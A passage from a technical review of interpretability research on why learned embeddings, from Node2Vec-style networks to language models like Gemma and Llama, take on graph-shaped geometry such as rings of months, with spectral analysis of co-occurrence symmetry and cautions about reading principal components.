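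With frozen random embeddings, the transformer failed to learn the task even after 50,000 passes through the data. This suggests that the arrangement of the embeddings matters, although freezing them also removes many trainable parameters. The task requires only a coarse arrangement, since the first step depends on which path a node is on, not on its position along the path.

### Projecting the embeddings on each eigenvector

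The smaller graphs allow a more detailed test. They include a 4×4 grid, a 15-node ring, a path-star with four paths and an irregular graph in two pieces. The simplest network follows Node2Vec, an earlier method for turning the nodes of a graph into vectors. It has embeddings but no layers between them, and the probability that v follows u is

p(u, v) = exp(φ(u) · φ(v)) / Σ over nodes w of exp(φ(u) · φ(w)).

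The embeddings have 100 dimensions, far more than the number of nodes, and the researchers used no regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. So nothing obvious forces the embeddings into a few dimensions.

Let V be the matrix whose rows are the embeddings, and e an eigenvector of length 1. At each stage of training, the researchers computed the projection ‖Vᵀe‖ for every eigenvector. Its square is the amount of variance along that eigenvector, so the projections together give more information than the energy. Random embeddings project about equally on all the eigenvectors. During training, the projections on the fast eigenvectors shrank towards zero, while those on a few slow ones levelled off. The researchers left out the constant pattern, and on the ring and the grid only two other projections remained, so the subspace overlap would be close to 1.

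Their explanation starts from the change that each training step makes, which is ηCV, where η is the learning rate and

C = (D⁻¹A − P) + (D⁻¹A − P)ᵀ.

D⁻¹A replaces each node's vector with the average of its neighbours' vectors, and P contains the network's current probabilities. If the embeddings start long and nearly at right angles, the network at first predicts that every node follows itself, so P is close to the identity matrix. On a ring, each gradient descent step then moves every embedding towards the average of its neighbours, which is the same smoothing that Yang and colleagues attribute to attention. Fast patterns shrink most quickly. As neighbouring embeddings become more alike, the probabilities in P spread over nearby nodes, and the slow patterns eventually stop shrinking.

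Noroozizadeh and colleagues call their proofs highly informal. They assume that the eigenvectors of C barely change during training, because they observed this. For a ring, we can at least calculate where training can stop. Suppose the embeddings of a 16-node ring form a perfect circle. P then multiplies the slowest waves by a factor that grows with the size of the circle. When the squared radius is 6.85, this factor is 0.924, the same as for averaging over neighbours. At that radius, C multiplies the slowest waves by 0 and every faster wave by a negative number, so the circle stays the same and any other variation shrinks.

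This circle also fits the training pairs as well as embeddings of any dimension can. The log-likelihood is a concave function of the inner products between embeddings, and at the circle no allowed change to those inner products can increase it. On a ring, the two-dimensional result therefore follows from the formula for the probabilities, without any special property of gradient descent. The researchers warn that on some graphs very long training could make the constant pattern dominate, collapsing the embeddings to one point.

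### The weaker match in transformers

Transformers trained on the same edges produce similar but less regular shapes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that transformers have the same preference for slow eigenvectors, but that some lookup storage "adulterates" the geometry. The Node2Vec-style network cannot use this storage in its ordinary form.

The comparison does not isolate lookup storage. The small transformers had 32 dimensions instead of 100, and trained for 500 steps on the grid and 700 on the ring, compared with 2,000 for the simple network. A transformer can also use fast eigenvectors, which would make its embeddings look untidy even if they held the entire graph.

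Experiments with a network that has one layer between its embeddings show more directly that the two kinds of storage compete. The researchers trained it on the 15-node ring without regularisation. When the initial embeddings were small (a standard deviation of 0.02), they developed a geometric arrangement. With a standard deviation of 1 and a low learning rate, the embeddings stayed nearly at right angles to each other and projected about equally on all the eigenvectors, as expected of a lookup table. Raising the learning rate or penalising large weights made the embeddings that started with a standard deviation of 1 more geometric.

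To check the difference, they removed the parts of the middle layer that connect different principal directions of the embeddings, then subtracted the highest score of any non-neighbour from the lowest score of any neighbour. This "geometric margin" was 7.87 for the small initial embeddings and −0.75 for the large ones. A positive margin confirms that the embeddings hold the edges, but a negative one is less conclusive because other settings of the remaining weights might still recover the edges.

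### Pictures and inner products

Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn that a three-dimensional picture can show a global shape when the embeddings contain only local information. In their example, the nodes of a chain have the embeddings (1, 1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 1, 0, …), (0, 0, 1, 1, …) and so on. Each node has an inner product of 1 with its neighbours and 0 with every other node, so the inner product is the same for a node two steps away and one at the far end. They drew most of their pictures with UMAP, which maps points using the distances between nearby ones, and they note that this method may itself add the global shape.

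Principal component analysis has the same weakness here as with neighbour averaging. If we close the chain into a 16-node ring, the subspace overlap is exactly 1, although the first two components account for only 27 per cent of the variance. The energy per unit variance is 1.14, about half the chance level. Distance correlation is a better warning sign, because it is 0.59 here and 0.975 for a real circle.

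The researchers therefore recommend comparing all pairs of embeddings by inner product or cosine. If similarity keeps falling as the number of steps between nodes grows, the arrangement is global. In their transformer trained on the ring, similarity fell gradually towards the opposite node. If only neighbours are similar, the test is inconclusive, because weaker directions may be obscuring a global layout in the slow directions. They use this test together with the projections and the margin, since each can mislead on its own.

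### When neighbours end up far apart

In some networks, neighbouring nodes have very different embeddings while nodes two steps apart have similar ones, so a line drawn through the nodes of a ring in order zigzags. Noroozizadeh and colleagues saw this mostly in networks with layers between the embeddings, especially without a penalty on large weights, and in networks that use separate input and output vectors for each token.

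When the embeddings form a perfect circle, the Node2Vec-style network gives its highest probability to the current node, even though that node never follows itself in the data. This happens because an embedding's inner product with itself is at least as large as with any other embedding of the same length. On the 16-node ring, the best-fitting circle gives 40 per cent to the current node and 24 per cent to each neighbour.

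The fast eigenvectors can correct this. One of them alternates between +1 and −1 around the ring, so the product of its values at two nodes is +1 if they are an even number of steps apart and −1 if they are an odd number apart. Subtracting this product from the scores lowers the current node's score and raises its neighbours' scores. The current node's probability falls to 10 per cent, and the neighbours' combined probability rises from 48 to 86 per cent. But adding the alternating coordinate to the embeddings raises their energy per unit variance from 0.15 to 0.64, which is a worse result even though the predictions have improved.

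The Node2Vec-style network cannot make this correction, because a plain inner product can only add the alternating term. A middle layer or separate input and output vectors can reverse the term's sign. The adjacency matrix A has positive eigenvalues for slow waves and negative eigenvalues for fast ones. On the 16-node ring, they range from 1.85 for the slowest waves to −2 for the alternating pattern. To reproduce A, a network needs both the positive and the negative eigenvalues.

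On its own, the alternating pattern has an energy per unit variance of 4, the maximum for this ring, compared with a mean of 2.13 for shuffled labels. Yet it follows the graph exactly, since every edge joins a +1 to a −1. A permutation test on the ring would miss the pattern if it counted only low energies as evidence of structure, but would detect it if it also counted high ones. On the two-step graph, which joins nodes two steps apart, the pattern's energy is zero.

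A mixture of slow and fast patterns is harder to detect. Suppose a network with a middle layer reproduces A exactly, and the variance of its embeddings along each eigenvector equals the absolute value of its eigenvalue. The energy per unit variance is then 2.22, close to chance, although the embeddings and the signs in the middle layer together contain every edge. The embeddings of neighbours are at right angles, while those of nodes two steps apart have a cosine of 0.35. A high or near-chance energy therefore does not show that the graph is absent. Projecting the embeddings onto all the eigenvectors would reveal the structure, because the variance would be larger at both the slow and fast ends of the spectrum than in the middle.

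Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested their explanation by adding self-edges, training pairs in which a node follows itself. A self-edge at every node adds 1 to each eigenvalue of A. On the 16-node ring, the eigenvalue of the slowest waves rises from 1.85 to 2.85 and that of the alternating pattern from −2 to −1, so the fastest patterns become much weaker. The Laplacian doesn't change, because a node is at distance zero from itself. On their 15-node ring, self-edges reduced the projections on the fastest eigenvectors and made similarity fall more smoothly with distance, as the explanation predicts.

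They suggest that this could also explain a result on two-step reasoning. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained networks on facts that lead from a to b and from b to c. The networks could not get from a to c until the researchers added examples that lead from b to itself. Lin and colleagues instead argue that the original facts never require the network to treat b as the same thing when it is an answer and when it is a question. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) supports this by proving, in a simplified setting, that such examples align the vectors for a and b and that two-step reasoning fails without them. Both explanations could be right. Comparing the projections on the fast eigenvectors with and without the extra examples would show whether zigzags contribute.

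### Words that share a next word

Zigzags also make sense if a model groups words by what can follow them. Every step on a grid changes chessboard colour, so neighbouring words have no possible next word in common, but words two steps apart have one or two. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* calls this kind of likeness predictive similarity. One of its measures is

K(x, y) = Σ over words w of √(p(w | x) p(w | y)),

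which is 1 if x and y have the same next-word probabilities and 0 if they share no next word. On a 4×4 grid, K is 0 for all neighbours, 0.5 for two inner words on a diagonal, and 0.71 for a corner and the inner word diagonally next to it. A model that arranges words by predictive similarity should therefore match the two-step graph.

In a simple example, each node's vector on the 16-node ring is the sum of two random vectors, one for each possible next node. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues found sums of this kind in trained networks that had memorised random facts, where a subject's embedding combined the vectors of its attributes (*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, 2026). The table compares the energy per unit variance of this arrangement with that of the others.

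| Vectors on the 16-node ring | Energy on the ring | Energy on the two-step graph |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect circle | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Alternating pattern | 4 | 0 |
| Embeddings that reproduce A | 2.22 | 1.44 |
| Sums of next-node vectors | 2.29 | 1.14 |
| Mean over shuffled labels | 2.13 | 2.13 |

All four arrangements score below chance on the two-step graph, but only the circle does on the ring. Self-edges have the expected effect here too, making predictive similarity match the ring. If a node can also follow itself, neighbours on the ring share two of their three possible next nodes, while nodes two steps apart share only one.

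*A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* proves a limit on the Dirichlet energy of a graph whose edges have the weights K. For the positions of the final-layer vectors along any direction of length 1,

energy ≤ (3π²/m²) × (average of K × δ²) + (12π²/m²) × K_max × ε.

The energy is half the average of K times the squared difference in position, over random pairs of contexts. The average on the right is over the same pairs, and δ is the Hellinger distance (a standard distance between probability distributions) between the true next-word probabilities in the two contexts. K_max is the largest value of K, and ε is the average squared Hellinger distance between the model's predictions and the true probabilities.

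The limit requires K to be symmetric, bounded and never negative, and it is only useful if ε is small. It also requires that, in a region containing almost all the vectors, the distance between two predictions is between m and L times the distance between their vectors. This last condition is the most important because it rules out widely separated vectors that lead to the same prediction.

For neighbours on a ring K is 0, so the energy limit allows any distance between them. The condition on distances is more restrictive. It uses the Fisher–Rao distance, which for perfect predictions is π between neighbours and 2π/3 between nodes two steps apart. Neighbours must then be at least π/L apart, and nodes two steps apart at most 2π/(3m). If L is less than 1.5 times m, neighbours must be further apart than nodes two steps apart, which is the zigzag. Real output layers may not meet this requirement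 on L and m. When a model gives almost no probability to the wrong words, its vector can often change a lot with little effect on the prediction, which makes m small.

If the vectors for the grid in Llama were made from next words, their first principal component would be the chessboard pattern, but Park and colleagues found a slow wave instead. The residual stream may explain the difference, because it acts as a self-connection and weakens the chessboard pattern.

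## Months and other word families with symmetric statistics

Researchers infer the ring of months from the calendar and then find it in language models' activations, even though the models aren't trained on a list of neighbouring months. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the ring to ordinary text. In Wikipedia, how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the interval between them, and this symmetry alone is enough to arrange the months in a circle.

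### From co-occurrence to a circle

The theory concerns word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word using only counts of which words appear close together. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur within 16 words of each other. The matrix

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

is positive for words that meet more often than chance and negative for words that meet less often. Earlier work had shown that these models in effect compute the leading eigenvectors of M. Each eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue, supplies one coordinate of the embeddings.

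Number the months from 0 to 11, and suppose that M depends only on the interval d between two months, so that Mᵢⱼ = c(d). Multiplying M by a wave with k cycles around the year gives, for month i,

Σ over d of c(d) cos(2πk(i + d)/12) = mₖ cos(2πki/12), where mₖ = Σ over d of c(d) cos(2πkd/12).

The sine terms cancel because each interval counts equally forwards and backwards. The wave is only scaled by mₖ, so it is an eigenvector, and the size of mₖ is the variance of the embeddings along it. If co-occurrence falls steadily as the interval grows, the embeddings vary most along the one-cycle waves, and a plot of the first two principal components shows a circle. The two-cycle waves bend this circle up and down in a third dimension, into the saddle shape that researchers compare to a Pringle.

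### Months, years and states

Karkada and colleagues tested this on 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 25,000. The predicted circle appears in their word embeddings and in Gemma 2 2B, which they prompted with "The month of the year is" and a month. Historical years form an open curve with kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years together. The representations of US states vary slowly across the map, although Gemma's first component mostly separates states whose names take two tokens, such as New York.

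"May" is out of place in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, so the researchers left it out when they computed the principal components. In Gemma, the prompt makes it clear that "May" means the month, and the distortion fades from layer to layer.

A linear probe can also provably recover a word's position from a few slow waves. Decoding dates or map coordinates from a model's activations is therefore not separate evidence that the model has a timeline or a map.

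*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) measured the match for months in a smaller Wikipedia corpus of 17 million words. The interval between two months accounts for 87 per cent of the variation in M. Over the first four principal components, the predicted and actual month vectors have an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the labels are shuffled. The shuffled value is well above zero because the researchers rotated each plane to get the best fit. The two results are closely linked, since exact symmetry in M would guarantee the waves. A language model is a harder test because it learns from much more than counts of word pairs.

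### Removing the months' own co-occurrences

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes only from passages that mention two months together. They describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they edited the matrix instead of the text. For every pair of months, they set Pᵢⱼ to PᵢPⱼ, which makes the corresponding entry of M zero. This changes 144 of 625 million entries. In the 1,000-dimensional embeddings computed from the edited matrix, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products between them closely matched the original co-occurrences that had been removed.

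Seasonal words supply the missing information. "Ski" appears more often near December than near August, and "beach" appears more often near August. Two months that share many seasonal words get similar vectors even if they never occur together. Ten seasonal words and the twelve months were enough to recover the circle, whereas the number words "one" to "seventeen" did not put the months in order. The error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of seasonal words.

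The limit on dimensions also matters because, with only 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the embeddings keep the strongest patterns in the matrix and lose most of the detail. The eigenvalues of the seasonal patterns grow with the number of seasonal words, while the edit affects only 144 entries regardless of vocabulary size.

The result shows that the ring of months can describe the geometry even when the ring's edges don't cause it. It doesn't show that a language model would behave the same way, because the researchers did not retrain one on edited text. Deleting real sentences would also remove some of the months' co-occurrences with seasonal words.

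### Chords and stars

Storan and colleagues extend the theory to other groups of symmetries. A group is a set of moves, such as rotations and reflections, that can be combined and undone. If the moves leave the co-occurrence statistics unchanged, the group determines the patterns that make up the embeddings. For rotations of a ring, these patterns are the familiar waves.

The musical example uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. The moves are transposition, which shifts every chord by the same interval, and inversion, which exchanges major and minor chords. A matrix with this symmetry has 19 independent values instead of 300, yet it accounts for 82 per cent of the variation in M. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords accounted for nearly as much. The first two components show the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement in which neighbouring chords are seven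 semitones apart. The predicted and actual chord vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.40 for shuffled labels.

ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, scored 0.91 against a shuffled value of 0.29. The researchers chose its third layer because the relevant pattern was strong there, and this choice favours a high score.

The last example is the night sky. If the co-occurrence of two stars depends only on the angle between them, the patterns are spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of waves on a ring. The three slowest are the three coordinates of a point on the sphere. In Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, the activations for 188 stars and constellations match these three patterns with an average cosine of 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled positions. Faster harmonics follow in roughly the expected order. Five of the seven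 models tested show this ordering clearly, but GPT-OSS-120B does not.

Embeddings made from four old stargazing guides gave a cosine of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled positions. This comparison is partly circular. The researchers chose the four guides from 24 astronomy books because their values of M correlated with the cosine of the angle between stars, which is exactly what the three slowest harmonics produce. Shuffling the positions after choosing the books does not correct for this selection. The next five harmonics provide a fairer test, and their match was only 0.39, against 0.27 for shuffled positions.

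### The same eigenvectors from different processes

The calculation for M applies to any Gram matrix K that stays the same when the ring rotates. The entries of K depend only on the interval between nodes, so whatever process produced K, its eigenvectors are the same waves as those of the ring's Laplacian. If the one-cycle waves have the most variance, the subspace overlap for k = 2 is exactly 1.

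The table compares five such matrices for the twelve months. In the first, the variance along each wave is 1/λ, as in the representations that Hauri and colleagues derived. In the second, co-occurrence falls to 58 per cent of its previous value with each additional month of separation. The other three come from averaging random vectors with their neighbours.

| Source of the Gram matrix | Variance of second wave ÷ first | Variance of third wave ÷ first | Energy per unit variance | Subspace overlap |
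|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Laplacian | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Exponential decline | 0.44 | 0.25 | 1.22 | 1 |
| One round of averaging | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Two rounds | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Three rounds | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 1 |

The energy would average 2.18 and the overlap 0.18 by chance. Every row would easily pass a permutation test. The energy does not reliably separate the processes either, since one round of averaging scores slightly better than the inverse Laplacian.

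A high overlap still shows that the slow waves come first, which symmetry alone does not guarantee. Suppose the twelve major chords form a perfect circle of fifths. On a ring that joins chords seven semitones apart, their energy per unit variance is 0.27 and their overlap is 1. On a ring that joins chords one semitone apart, the energy is 3.73 and the overlap is 0. Both rings have the same waves as eigenvectors, but a wave that is slow on one is fast on the other. The overlap therefore tests which chords are close together, not how they came to be close.

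### The variance profile as a test

The variances along successive waves contain the information that the overlap discards. On the twelve-month ring, the first two eigenvalues of the Laplacian are 0.268 and 1, so an inverse Laplacian gives the second wave 0.27 times the variance of the first. One round of averaging multiplies the two waves by 1.866 and 1.5, so the variance ratio is (1.5/1.866)², or 0.65.

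The month embeddings of Storan and colleagues have variances of 2.17 and 1.59 along the two one-cycle waves, and 0.88 and 0.76 along the two two-cycle waves. Under perfect symmetry, the variances within each pair would be equal. The average variance of the two-cycle pair is 0.44 times that of the one-cycle pair, which fits neither an inverse Laplacian nor a single round of averaging. This ratio fits an exponential decline, but two rounds of averaging would give nearly the same value. Measuring the three-cycle waves would distinguish these two explanations, since their variance relative to the one-cycle waves should be 0.25 under exponential decline and 0.08 under two rounds of averaging.

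We know the process behind these embeddings because the researchers computed them directly from M. The test would be more useful on a language model's activations, but unrelated variance in the activations could distort the ratios. If that variance adds the same amount to every wave, it leaves the eigenvectors unchanged but pushes all the ratios towards 1, so a noisy inverse Laplacian could look like one round of averaging. Karkada and colleagues found a similar effect in the text statistics, where a month's co-occurrence with itself does not follow the exponential curve and shifts every eigenvalue by a constant.

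Comparing differences between the variances removes the constant. The second variance minus the third, divided by the first minus the second, is 0.18 for an inverse Laplacian and 1.01 for one round of averaging, regardless of the constant's size. Variance concentrated in a few waves would still distort this ratio. Storan and colleagues point out that the profile also depends on the corpus, because two collections of text can have the same symmetry but very different eigenvalues.

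### Waves from smooth data

Researchers in other fields have mistaken such waves for evidence of a particular process. Geneticists used to map the principal components of gene frequencies across continents and interpret the gradients as traces of ancient migrations. In 2008, John Novembre and Matthew Stephens showed that sine and cosine patterns appear whenever genetic similarity declines with distance. The maps are therefore poor evidence for migrations. The blog post *Sines of expansion* (2008) notes that the finding does not rule out migrations, and that the same patterns appear in greenish warblers.

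Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) responded in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* by building the expected similarity between nearby places into the component analysis. Neuroscientists face the same problem with recordings over time. Maxwell Shinn (2023) showed that smooth data can have oscillating principal components even when nothing in the data oscillates, and called these "phantom oscillations". Dyer and Kording (2023), commenting on that work in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, warn that principal components maximise variance and need not match the most intuitive explanation of the data.

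A random walk shows how strong the effect can be. If a vector with thousands of entries moves in a new random direction at each step, the squared distance between any two of sixteen successive positions is nearly proportional to the number of steps between them. Commute times on a 16-node line follow the same rule, so the Gram matrix is almost exactly the inverse Laplacian of that line. The principal components are the Laplacian's low eigenvectors, and the first two account for 77 per cent of the variance. The energy per unit variance is 0.35, compared with 2 for shuffled labels. These scores match those of a representation deliberately built from the graph's eigenvectors, even though the vector only moved at random.

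### Where the symmetry and spectral accounts differ

One reply is that symmetry and the Laplacian describe the same fact. With an exponential decline, this is literally true. If co-occurrence falls by a factor q with each month, the formula of Karkada and colleagues for the variance along a wave can be rewritten as

mₖ ∝ 1 / (λₖ + (1 − q)²/q),

where λₖ is the wave's eigenvalue on the ring. M is then the inverse of the Laplacian plus a constant, apart from its overall scale. The same matrix gives the expected visits of a random walk around the months that has a fixed chance of stopping at each step, about 13 per cent for q = 0.58. An embedding model that factorises these statistics does compute the ring's low eigenvectors, even though nobody gave it a ring.

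The accounts make different predictions when the statistics depart from the assumed graph. A graph that links the years in a plain line does not predict bends at 1914 or 1939, but co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia do. A researcher could add the bends to the graph by weighting its edges with those counts, but the graph would then be a summary of the text rather than an independent hypothesis.

Less symmetric graphs can also help, because different processes then produce different eigenvectors. Even a line of evenly spaced words has this property, since its ends break the symmetry. If co-occurrence declines exponentially with distance, the frequencies of the waves on a line depend on the rate of decline, whereas the Laplacian's frequencies are fixed. But the difference may be too small to measure. If co-occurrence falls to 37 per cent over half the length of a long line, the first component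 still has an overlap of 0.99 with the Laplacian's first low eigenvector. It would make sense to calculate such overlaps before an experiment and choose an irregular graph on which the candidate processes produce clearly different eigenvectors.

The 4×4 grid is not irregular enough to show whether a model averages neighbours or factorises co-occurrence statistics. Karkada and colleagues suggest that language models may compute the co-occurrence statistics of the walk and, in effect, factorise them. They calculated embeddings for a 4×4 grid, with co-occurrence declining exponentially with distance, and got a faithful centre with distorted edges. The plots that Park and colleagues made from Llama look much the same, so their distorted edges fit this account as well as they fit neighbour averaging.

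A more direct test would be to retrain a model without any passage that links December to January. If the circle depends on direct links between neighbouring months, it would become a line, and in the line's spectral layout December and January are almost as far apart as January and July. If the circle depends on seasonal words instead, the two months should stay close. The distance between December and January would show the difference much more clearly than subspace overlap, because the line's layout still has an overlap of 0.87 with the circle's.
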